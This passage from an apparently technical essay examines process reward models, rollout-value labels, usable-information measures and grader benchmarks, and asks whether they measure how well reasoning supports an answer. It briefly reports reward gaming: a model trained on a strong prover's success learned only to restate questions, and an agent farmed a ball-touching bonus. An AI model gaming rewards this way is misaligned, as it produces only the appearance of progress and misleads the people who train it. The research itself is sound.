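Like D, the reward also depends on the starting point, so even a decisive step gets little reward if the prover was already likely to succeed. If the prover can solve the problem from anywhere, every step gets a reward near zero, just as a logically omniscient reader learns nothing from a proof. Setlur and colleagues found that rewarding a model for a strong prover's chance of success after each step, rather than for the change in that chance, could produce a model that only rephrased the question. A strong prover succeeds just as often after a restatement, so restating the question gets as much reward as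 solving it.

They therefore look for provers of moderate strength. A prover can be made stronger by letting a model try $K$ times and keeping the best attempt. If the selection is perfect, the prover's chance of success is $1 - (1 - v)^K$, the same formula as for the hard label. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 0.1 chance of success and another leaves it with 0.3. With four attempts, the chances become 0.34 and 0.76, so the prover separates the two steps better than the model alone does. With 32 attempts, they become 0.97 and almost 1, and the difference nearly vanishes.

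In experiments with Google's Gemma models, four attempts worked best for guiding a search, and a 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than as its own prover. Compared with scoring complete solutions, the method was over 8% more accurate in search and needed between a sixth and a fifth as many samples in reinforcement learning. These results are good reasons to use progress rewards for finding answers, but they don't establish that the rewards measure support. Adding up the rewards over a chain gives a first indication of whether they do.

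### Why every correct chain gets the same total

When we add the rewards for a chain of $T$ steps, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \cdots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = V_T - V_0$$

The sum telescopes to the end value minus the start value, $V_T - V_0$. Once the chain has stated its answer, $V_T$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Every correct solution to a question therefore gets the same total, $1 - V_0$, whether it reached the answer by sound reasoning or by luck.

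The table applies this to the three ticket chains introduced at the start, using invented but plausible values. Suppose the prover solves the sum 60% of the time when given only the question.

| Chain | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Cancelling chain | −0.30 | +0.65 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Bare assertion | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.02 | +0.40 |

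The line "a quarter of 60 is 20" gets the highest reward. The arithmetic is false, but the line contains the right number, and the prover only needs to copy it. Averaging the rewards instead of adding them wouldn't help, since the average is the same total divided by the number of steps. Among correct solutions to one question, averaging would favour the shortest.

For training, telescoping is an advantage. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. If the bonus is instead the difference between the values of successive states, leaving the ball cancels what the agent gained by reaching it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such bonuses leave the best policies unchanged. *TACO* (2026) applies this result to a language model that uses tools,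 but cautions that its training method only approximates the theorem's conditions. Telescoping therefore stops a model from collecting endless bonuses, but it also prevents the total from measuring support.

The rewards for individual steps can still affect what a model learns. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjusted rollout-based credits to sum to zero within each solution. Even so, the credits changed the training update, and the part that no reweighting of whole solutions could have reproduced made up at least 86% of the update's length. The individual rewards therefore have to be judged separately from their sum.

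### An error that gets repaired and a truth that leads nowhere

The first line of the cancelling chain, that one ticket in four was a child ticket, is invalid. In the table it lowers the prover's chance of success only from 0.60 to 0.30, because some continuations correct the share. With a 0.30 chance of success, the rollouts will still label this invalid step correct 94% of the time.

Suppose the chain had instead begun, "60 is even, so the numbers of adult and child tickets are both even or both odd." This is true and it follows. But a weak model might then list pairs such as 30 and 30 or 28 and 32, and settle on one of them. If the model's chance of success falls to 0.05, the step gets the negative label 66% of the time and a progress reward of −0.55, which is worse than the −0.30 for the invalid step.

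A better model would ignore the remark about even numbers and solve the sum anyway. The label would then change from negative to positive, although the step and everything before it were the same. How much support a chain gives also depends on a reader's abilities, but in a different way, because a reader uses a step to check the conclusion, while the completer continues writing from the step and can immediately ignore it.

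Value and validity agree more closely in formal mathematics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal value that rises as long as a proof is free of errors and collapses at the first one. This works because the final test covers the whole proof, so a proof with a false step cannot succeed, whereas an answer key tests only the last line. Even in Lean, though, a real prover's chance of success could fall after a valid but unhelpful step, so a fall in value doesn't show that the step was invalid.

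### Which labels teach a PRM to find errors?

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, shows that the mismatch causes problems in practice. The team trained PRMs on different kinds of labels and tested each PRM in two ways. ProcessBench tests how well a PRM finds the first error in a solution. In best-of-eight selection, a model writes eight solutions to each problem, the PRM chooses one, and only that solution's final answer is graded.

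| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, with less than a third as much data as the larger rollout set. Part of that lead could come from the solutions, which also differed between the two sets. But the rollouts and the judge labelled the same 860,000 samples, so the 6.4-point gap between them must come from the labels.

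Best-of-eight selection barely shows this. The PRMs trained on the larger rollout set, on the judge's labels and on the human labels score within one point of each other, in the opposite order. A majority vote among the eight answers does better than any of them, at 66.2%.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and checked those with the right answer by hand for flawed steps. They found flawed steps in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K (school mathematics), 11.9% on MATH (competition problems), 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A PRM that correctly rejects one of these flawed solutions gets no credit under best-of-eight selection and may score lower for it. Most flaws in the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined were harmless, and some of these may have been too, so 43.4% may overestimate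 the share of correct Omni-MATH answers that lacked support.

When Zhang and colleagues tested the PRMs only on solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, the two trained on rollouts caught 3.8% and 22.2% of the faults. The one trained on the judge's labels caught 26.2%, and the one trained on human labels 38.2%. (Model judges have a related weakness for right answers.)

A stricter threshold does not improve the rollout labels. When Zhang and colleagues gradually raised the number of successes required for a positive label, the F1 score fell from 40.2 under the any-of-eight rule to 29.5 under the strictest rule, probably because a strict rule rejects more of the sound steps in hard problems. A single threshold on value cannot separate a sound step in a hard problem from a repairable mistake in an easy one.

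Some published PRMs also depended heavily on the final answer. In four of the eleven the team examined, the last step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Not every PRM trained on rollouts showed this pattern, as the figure for one was only 9.1%.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on the labels. For PRMs trained on rollouts, selecting solutions by the last score alone worked better than using the product or the minimum, as expected, because the last score already reflects every earlier step. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, which rate the steps themselves, the product and the minimum worked at least as well as the last score.

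### Repairing the labels

Researchers have since tried to bring rollout labels closer to judgments of correctness. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and a judging model agreed on where the first error was. This filter removed half of a set of 3 million samples and raised the F1 score of a PRM trained on hard labels from 40.2 to 66.5. With soft labels, the score rose only to 49.3. They argue that a soft label is misleading for a sound step because the completer's uncertainty about later steps lowers the label for this one.

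Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, correct rollout values without using a stronger judge. They observe that a weak completer often fails from sound steps, which makes the first error appear too early, while a completer that repairs mistakes makes it appear too late. For steps near the apparent error, they divide the rollout value by the completer's success rate on the whole question and cap the result at 1. If a completer solves a question 40% of the time from the start and 36% of the time after a certain step, that step scores 0.9.

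This correction changes the measure of support to the ratio $P(H \mid E) / P(H)$, the quantity inside the relevance measure R, where $H$ is "the completer will finish correctly" and $E$ is the text so far. The ratio adjusts for a completer that is bad at the question overall, so a sound step in a hard problem no longer looks wrong. But an invalid step that the completer nearly always repairs would also get 0.9. Together with a more careful choice of training samples, the method raised the F1 score on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

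Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) address repaired errors in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They hold that whether a step is correct depends on the reasoning itself and should not vary with the model that continues it. They use a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. When one Qwen model wrote the continuations, this raised agreement with human labels from 61.0% to 71.0%. In the ticket example, continuations that went back to fix "one in four" would count as failures, but any that reached 20 through a second mistake would still count as successes.

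The opposite error is harder to fix, because a failed continuation contains no sign that the earlier step was sound. Xie and colleagues had the PRM revise its training labels wherever its predictions differed strongly from them, then retrained it. On ProcessBench, the F1 score was 30.4 with plain rollout labels, 44.3 after they removed the repaired errors, and 57.4 after several rounds of revision. Two of these three repairs rely on a model that reads the steps, whereas counting correct answers doesn't use the steps' content.

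### Flawed reasoning can still help a model

Unsound steps may still be useful to a model. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave a model worked examples with invalid reasoning before each question. In one problem, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35, which leaves 39. The invalid solution started with the 10 more chocolates that the sister had, added 35 to get 45, and subtracted an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

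The model, an early version of GPT-3.5, answered 15.4% of school mathematics questions correctly when the examples had no reasoning, 48.5% when the reasoning was valid and 39.5% when it was invalid. The invalid examples produced almost three quarters of the gain that the valid ones did. A progress reward would give them +0.24, although their reasoning did not support any answer. Examples with reasoning unrelated to the question lowered accuracy to 11.0%.

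When the model reached the right answer after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were nearly always valid. Wang, Min and colleagues suggest that the model mainly learned from the examples what form an answer should take. The model is old, and an example placed before a question has a different role from a step in the solution, but the result is an early and clear case of unsound text making a correct finish more likely.

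Flawed solutions can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for invalid steps in solutions by three other models, and found them in 20% to 40% of the solutions with correct answers. They also report that many models used for this purpose flag trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction, so the true share may be lower. When they trained one of the three models with rewards for correct answers only, its accuracy rose steadily but the flawed share stayed at about 30%.

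They then gave flawed solutions the same negative reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. Learning from flawed solutions had helped it early on, when it could write few sound ones, but hindered it later.

FAPO's final method gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. Training compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. While wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, the average is below 0, so a flawed solution scores above average and training reinforces it. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, the average rises above 0 and training discourages flawed solutions. The method improved accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

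### What rollout value is good for

Setlur and colleagues would dispute that rollout labels are bad. They want a model that reaches right answers, and such a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a solution. They therefore reject the common view that process rewards should mainly judge mathematical correctness.

This seems right for search. A program that explores many partial solutions can continue only a few of them, so it needs an estimate of which ones are likely to finish correctly. Continuing from the valid remark about even numbers would waste computation, while a mistake that the model usually corrects may do little harm. Setlur and colleagues add that using value alone can misdirect a search, because the search may select a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position over one that raised it by 0.20 from a weak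 position. Progress measures how much the step itself changed that chance.

Value is an even more natural measure for software agents, because an action such as opening a web page does not follow from premises and so cannot be valid or invalid. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores an agent's actions by their "promise", the expected chance of later success, and by the progress from one action to the next.

The case is less simple for training, where the aim is to credit each step for its part in reaching an answer. A progress reward could reinforce the false step "a quarter of 60 is 20" on the ticket sum. Over many questions, false arithmetic should usually lower the chance of success, so training would discourage it. But in the FAPO experiment, the share of flawed chains did not fall on its own, and penalizing them made the model more accurate. Someone who cares only about right answers therefore still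 has some reason to check the steps.

Estimating value also takes a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues compared rollout-based step rewards with rewards for final answers alone, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and four continuations from each of five points in a solution. After the same number of updates, the model trained on step rewards was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. But the continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated, so with equal amounts of text, step rewards allowed 50 updates and answer rewards 584. The model trained on step rewards was then 14.3 points less accurate, and at equal training time it was 7.8 points less accurate. Setlur and colleagues train a PRM in advance and do not sample new continuations at every update, so their results do not conflict with these. The defence shows that value is the right quantity to estimate for search and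 credit, but not that estimating it is always worth the computation.

It is a mistake to call this quantity correctness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) avoids this by defining the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the text so far. Gadetsky and colleagues also distinguish PRMs that estimate this probability from those that judge the steps themselves. The label "has potential" was accurate too, but developers cause confusion when they train a model on it and present the score as a judgment of the reasoning.

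A well-calibrated score of 0.95 after the last line is still a good reason to believe the answer. Like Hardy's reason for trusting Ramanujan's unproved claims, it rests on a track record, in this case how often such text has ended in a right answer. The bare assertion can therefore score as high as the derivation.

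## Does a chain support an answer if a reader becomes more confident of it?

Estimating a rollout value requires sampling many continuations. It takes less compute to give a language model the question and the chain, then look up the probability it assigns to the correct answer. If that probability is higher than it was without the chain, the chain has made this model, called the reader, more confident of the answer. Several measures and training rewards use the reader's confidence as a sign of how well the chain supports the answer.

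### Information that a reader can use

The theory behind these measures starts from a puzzle about encrypted messages. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, an opponent's encrypted messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does, since a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt them. But they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, which is the set of predictive models a reader can use. Each model $f$ takes an input $x$, or no input, and returns a probability for every possible $y$. The reader's uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest average surprise that any model in the family achieves:

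$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers this uncertainty:

$$\text{usable information} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

This equals Shannon's measure if the family contains every possible function, but the two can differ for any smaller family. Processing a message never adds Shannon information about the plans, but decrypting it does add usable information.

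This suits reasoning chains because the ticket derivation adds no Shannon information about the answer once the question is given, but it can add usable information for a bounded reasoner.

To score a single chain, we need a version of the measure for single cases. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one model $g'$ to predict $y$ from $x$ and another model $g$ to predict $y$ without it. The pointwise information is

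$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 \frac{g'[x](y)}{g[\varnothing](y)}$$

*Conditional probing* (2021) extends usable information to cases where the reader already has another input, such as the question. By this measure, a chain that raises the reader's probability for the right answer from 0.60 to 0.98 scores log₂(0.98/0.60), or 0.71 bits. A chain that lowers the probability gets a negative score.

The pointwise form uses the same formula as the relevance measure R, the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior. But its prior and posterior come from two separately trained models, so it doesn't measure a change in a single reader's confidence.

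### Explanations that give away the answer

Researchers first used measures like this to grade the explanations, or rationales, that models give for their answers. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. An explanation scores 1 if the reader predicts the model's answer only when shown the explanation, −1 if the reader predicts it only without the explanation, and 0 otherwise.

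An explanation can also help by stating the answer, which is called answer leakage. Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if the reader can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. By this test, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. They did not regard leaking as a fault in itself, but to keep it from dominating the result, they averaged the scores for leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, then averaged those two numbers.

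This adjusts the score of a whole dataset but does not separate good explanations from bad ones within a group. The ticket derivation and the bare assertion both contain the answer, so both leak, and they get the same score. The measure is also undefined if every explanation in a dataset leaks.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, wanted to penalize explanations that merely restate the question with its answer. For "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", such a restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They give this restatement $b$ to both models and the explanation $r$ to only one of them:

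$$\text{REV} = \log \frac{g[r, b](y)}{g'[b](y)}$$

An explanation that only repeats $b$ adds nothing, so it should score about zero. REV also uses probabilities, whereas the earlier measure recorded only whether predictions were right or wrong, so REV can measure partial help. On one set of commonsense questions, restatements scored 0.425 and human-written explanations 0.365 under leakage-adjusted simulatability. Under REV, restatements scored 0.013 and human-written explanations 0.284.

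But the restatement contains the answer. If the model $g'$ learns to copy the answer from it, the model already assigns that answer a probability close to 1, and even an excellent explanation can hardly raise it. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) raise this problem and return to a baseline that is given only the question, then try to make the reader ignore the words that give the answer away.

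RORA first trains a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. This model is too simple to reason, so the words that most affect its predictions probably leak the answer. Another model rewrites those words so that some versions of the explanation point to "true" and others to "false". RORA then trains the reader on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that helps predict the answer in only some of them. The score is the reader's gain in log probability over the baseline.

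They tested it on yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation for that question lists facts, including that people can ride horses. The table gives average scores. "Plain" means usable information without correction for leaks.

| Explanation | Plain | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, then the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
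| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone ("The answer is True") | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Under plain usable information, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the facts. A score of 0.673 is close to the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), the most a reader can gain on a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. Under RORA, the facts score well above the bare answer, and their score hardly changes when the answer follows them. RORA still gives some credit for leaks, though. On the commonsense questions, restatements scored 0.325, a quarter of the 1.30 for human-written explanations.

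RORA also ranked explanations by four language models in the same order as human raters did, although its correlation with ratings of individual explanations was only about 0.36. Raters were told that an explanation supports an answer if it is related to the answer and reading it increases their belief in the answer. They were also told to ignore whether the answer was true. The agreement is therefore evidence that RORA measures what makes people more confident, but not that it measures good reasoning. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA is not sensitive to whether an explanation is factual or consistent.

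### Rewards from the probability of a known answer

The same idea is now a training method. In subjects such as law or chemistry, a program often can't tell whether a free-form answer matches the answer key. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid having to check. Their method, VeriFree, has a model write a chain $z$ for a question $x$, puts the reference answer $y^*$ where the model's own answer would go, and rewards the chain with the probability the model gives to it:

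$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

VeriFree's reward has the same form as firmness, because it is the final probability of $y^*$ after the chain, with nothing subtracted. If only one string counts as correct, this probability equals the average outcome reward the chain would earn if the model wrote its answer many times. VeriFree calculates that average directly, which makes training less noisy. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for training with a separate model that checked the answers.

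Zhou and colleagues also explain how two earlier methods could teach a model to give answers that don't match its reasoning. Suppose a chain ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The earlier methods still train the model at full strength to write "6" after that chain. VeriFree multiplies this part of the training by the probability the model gives "6" after the chain, so a chain that points to 7 has little effect.

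Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, make two changes. They average the probabilities of the tokens (pieces of text) in the reference answer instead of multiplying them. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but barely changes the average. They also subtract the score $r'$ that the reference answer gets without any reasoning:

$$\hat{r} = \text{clip}(r - r')$$

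The reward now has the form of the difference measure D. Clipping keeps it between 0 and 1, so a chain that makes the right answer less likely gets the same reward as one that leaves its probability unchanged. The subtraction raised accuracy from 52.7% to 55.4% on one science test and from 54.1% to 56.5% on another. Across seven tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.6% with this method, 52.6% with rule-based checks of its answers and 49.4% with VeriFree.

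To test the reward, Yu and colleagues had people mark sampled responses as correct or incorrect. Rewards from a reader with only 0.5 billion parameters separated the two better than a model trained to check answers did. Leakage probably helps, because a chain that has already concluded "20" makes the reference answer "20" very likely and "15" very unlikely. The reward therefore partly measures whether the model's answer matches the reference answer. That is useful for grading answers, but it doesn't show that the chain supports them.

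Later methods vary the formula. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), NOVER ranks the chains for a question by how well they predict the reference answer, and Direct Reasoning Optimization gives more weight to the parts of the answer whose probability varies most from chain to chain. *DARL* (2026) calls this type of reward the model's confidence in the reference answer. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithm of the probability and interprets it as a measure of how well the reasoning "supports the ground-truth answer" under the current model.

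*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these rewards and found that only the logarithmic ones worked in every setting. Using the plain probability as the reward fails for long answers, because the chance of producing a long text word for word is practically zero whatever the chain contains. On mathematics with short answers, the rewards led to similar accuracy.

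When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained with the logarithmic reward on long written proofs, its chains shrank from an average of 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. Its average log probability per token of the reference proofs was −1.112, almost exactly what it reached when trained without chains (−1.113). Forcing the model to keep its chains long made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the model may reason internally while it writes a long answer. In these tasks the reference answer is itself a proof, so it contains the support for the theorem, and none of that support is lost if the chain before it disappears.

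### Comparing the right answer with wrong ones

These rewards score whole chains. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, published a method in April 2026 that scores single steps, and so produces labels for training a process reward model (PRM). It compares the right answer $A$ with $M$ wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$ to the question $q$:

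$$r_i = \log \frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

The first term is R for the right answer, and the second is the average of R over the wrong ones. If the reader's probabilities are coherent, Bayes's theorem lets us rewrite each ratio. With one wrong answer, the reward becomes

$$r_i = \log \frac{p(s_i \mid q, A)}{p(s_i \mid q, \tilde{A})}$$

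This has the same form as L, the log likelihood ratio, and equals L if the two answers are the only possibilities. With several wrong answers, it is an average of such comparisons.

The likelihood ratio is a better interpretation of the reward than the one Lee and colleagues give, which is that it approximates the Jeffreys divergence. That divergence measures how far a step changes the reader's probabilities overall. It is never negative, but their rewards ranged from about −3 to 3. It would also be high for a step that makes the reader favour a wrong answer, since such a step changes the probabilities a lot, yet that step should score badly.

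They labelled the steps of 80,000 mathematical solutions, with four wrong answers per question, and trained a PRM with 4 billion parameters on the labels. Labelling took 84% less time than sampling eight rollouts from each step and required 98% less generated text. The PRM's F1 score for finding first errors on ProcessBench was 34.6, compared with 27.7 for a PRM trained on rollout labels and 36.6 for one trained on progress rewards. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions to competition problems, theirs scored 48.2%, the one trained on rollout labels 45.4%, and the one trained on progress rewards 47.2%.

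Another experiment shows what the wrong answers contribute. The AUC is the chance that a PRM scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Labels | AUC | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise for the right answer only | 0.419 | 15.5 |
| Fall for the wrong answers only | 0.725 | 24.7 |
| Both | 0.765 | 39.5 |

(The last F1 score differs from the 34.6 in the main results.) A PRM trained only on labels with the shape of R did worse than random guessing. A control with random labels for every step after the first scored 0.379, which isn't much lower. The test counts every step after the first error as wrong, which penalizes good corrections, but it applied the same rule to all the PRMs.

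Lee and colleagues think a step can raise the probability of the right answer without giving any reason to reject wrong ones. For instance, if the right answer is 20, the step "the answer must be a whole number" makes 20 more likely, but also 15 and 30. Subtracting the rise in probability for wrong answers from the rise for the right one removes the increase they share.

### Hiding the answer in the ticket chains

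The contrastive reward still can't detect a bare assertion. "The shop sold 20 child tickets" makes 20 much more likely and 15 much less likely, so it gets full credit on both terms. VeriFree and RLPR replace only the answer at the end of a response, so any "20" earlier in the chain remains.

An obvious remedy is to hide every "20" before showing the chain to the reader. The table shows the results for the three ticket chains and a fourth, which reads: "The shop sold 40 adult tickets. The other 20 were child tickets." The probabilities are invented. The reader gives 20 a probability of 0.60 before seeing any chain, and the scores are pointwise information in bits.

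| Chain | Full text | Score | "20" hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Cancelling chain | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.20 | −1.58 |
| Bare assertion | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| "40 adult tickets" | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The derivation and the bare assertion get the same score when the reader sees the full text. Hiding the answer helps a great deal with the first three chains. The derivation still contains 3c = 60, which the reader can solve, while what remains of the bare assertion contains nothing useful. In the cancelling chain, the reader has to calculate a quarter of 60 and gets 15, which exposes the error that the written "20" hid.

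The fourth chain passes the test, because the reader can still subtract 40 from 60 to get 20. But it gives no reason to think that the shop sold 40 adult tickets, so it is as much an assertion as the third. We could also hide the 40 and anything else that lets the reader work out the answer, but then we would have to hide 3c = 60. That equation deserves credit because the derivation gets it from the question, and hiding words can't establish that.

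Hiding words can also create new clues. Jiang and colleagues found that models learned to use traces of negation. English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, so if we hide "does not" in "he does not ride", the bare form "ride" where we would expect "rides" suggests the missing negation. RORA therefore rewrites leaking words instead of hiding them.

### Persuasion without support

Even if nothing leaked, a reader could become more confident for a bad reason. A chain might argue that shops like round numbers and that 20 is the roundest number in the right range. If this raises the reader's probability for 20, the chain gets credit on every measure in this family. An explanation of a wrong answer can also get a positive REV score if it favours that answer and adds something beyond a restatement. Chen and colleagues accept this and recommend using REV alongside accuracy.

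Rewards based on a reference answer avoid part of the problem, since they never credit a chain for making a wrong answer more likely. They can still credit a chain that uses a fallacy to make the right answer more likely.

One reply is that a good reader would not fall for the fallacy. If it knew how often arguments like this accompany right answers, its confidence would rise only as far as that record justified. But that confidence would come from the record, like Hardy's trust in Ramanujan, and not from the content of the argument. Training encourages this kind of trust. Chen and colleagues train REV's models on human explanations paired with correct answers, so the models can learn that the answer an explanation favours is usually right without learning to tell whether the explanation is good.

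### A proof of what the reader already expected

These scores have the same weakness as R and D. They give a proof little credit if the reader already expected its conclusion. If the reader already gave the conclusion a probability of 0.99, the pointwise score can be at most 0.014 bits and RLPR's reward about 0.01. Under leakage-adjusted simulatability, a proof gets no credit if the reader would have guessed correctly without it.

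This matters little for training, because these methods compare chains for the same question, which all start from the same probability, and the model has little left to learn from questions it already answers reliably. Yu and colleagues even drop questions on which the rewards hardly vary. It becomes a problem when someone compares scores across questions or reads a low score as a sign of weak reasoning.

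Another reply is to use a measure with the same form as L, which can score a strong argument highly even if the reader already expected the answer. The contrastive reward has nearly that form, but when the reader expected the answer, it is reliable only if the reader's very small probabilities for wrong answers are accurate.

### Choosing the reader

The scores also depend on which model is the reader. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared pointwise scores from different models and found correlations above 0.80 on one set of inference problems, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on a set of sentences to judge for grammar. With reasoning chains, a reader that can solve the problem alone gives every chain a low score, and one that can't follow the algebra may score the derivation no higher than a list of symbols.

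Xu and colleagues regard this dependence on the reader as an advantage because it makes assumptions about the reader explicit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) likewise calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". On this view, support should be relative to a suitably chosen bounded reader. The example of 8051 and its factors supports this, since a proof that helps one reader may be unnecessary for another.

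For the ticket sum, a suitable reader would know school algebra and have seen the question, but would not have worked out the answer. These conditions are easy to meet with a small model. The reader would also have to refuse to believe "40 adult tickets" just because the chain contains it, reject the argument from round numbers, and take account of any defeaters in the question. If a reader did all this, its confidence after reading would be a good guide to inferential warrant. (Whether a chain that is sufficient for such a reader was also the model's own reason for its answer is a separate matter.)

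But such a reader has to check whether each claim comes from the question or follows from earlier steps, as the entailment graders do. The rise in its confidence would then summarize the results of those checks. None of the readers in these experiments met the conditions. Most were trained to predict answers, and accepting an unsupported "20" helps them do that when the texts they read are usually right. RORA's training against leaks comes closest, but it teaches the reader to ignore certain words without teaching it to check whether claims are supported.

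## Do graders notice missing support when the answer is right?

Suppose a grader ignores a solution's steps, works out the answer itself, and approves the solution if the final answer matches. It will correctly approve sound solutions with right answers and reject faulty solutions with wrong ones, but it will also approve every faulty solution with a right answer. Only solutions of this last kind can show that the grader ignores the steps, so a test with few of them will give it a high score. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also describes flawed reasoning with a correct answer as the most critical case.

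### Right answers with the support removed

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset of such solutions, which they published in June 2026 and have since updated. They call it VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". It has 1,001 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. They started from sound solutions and spoiled them in four ways:

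- *Missing premises* (258 solutions). They deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on a figure that the question no longer supplies.
- *Missing reasoning* (228). They deleted an essential step from the solution.
- *Shuffled reasoning* (259). They put the steps in random order.
- *Circular reasoning* (256). A language model replaced the solution with confident academic prose that merely asserts the answer. A sample text for 3x − 5 = 7 declares that x must be 4 "to maintain algebraic harmony".

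Two control sets, each with 861 solutions, use the same pool of problems. One contains the original sound solutions, and the other contains faulty solutions with wrong answers. Graders marked every solution from 0 to 3, using a rubric with six examples. Sun and colleagues counted a judgment as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a faulty one got less than 3.

All nine language models tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. On the controls, the models gave full marks to more than 90% of the sound solutions and to at most 2.6% of the faulty ones. But GPT-5 judged only 51.6% of the spoiled solutions correctly, and OpenAI's older o1 only 25.2%. The two best results were 83.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 78.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

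A language model had written the faulty controls, so graders might have recognized them by their style. To rule this out, the researchers generated 240 new ones that imitated the style of the sound solutions. Five models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them.

The researchers also tested 195 people, using only school-level problems. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three of each kind. They solved 80.8% of the problems and judged 74.5% of the spoiled solutions correctly, a drop of 6.3 percentage points. GPT-5's drop was more than 40 points. People took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem, while the models wrote more when judging spoiled solutions than when solving problems.

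People benefited partly from being strict. They withheld full marks from 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model did so for more than 9.5%. A fairer comparison subtracts this rate from the rate at which each grader withheld full marks from spoiled solutions. The difference is about 58 points for people, between 42 and 48 for GPT-5, and at least 74 for Claude Fable 5. So the best model distinguished sound solutions from spoiled ones better than people did, even though some of its problems were harder.

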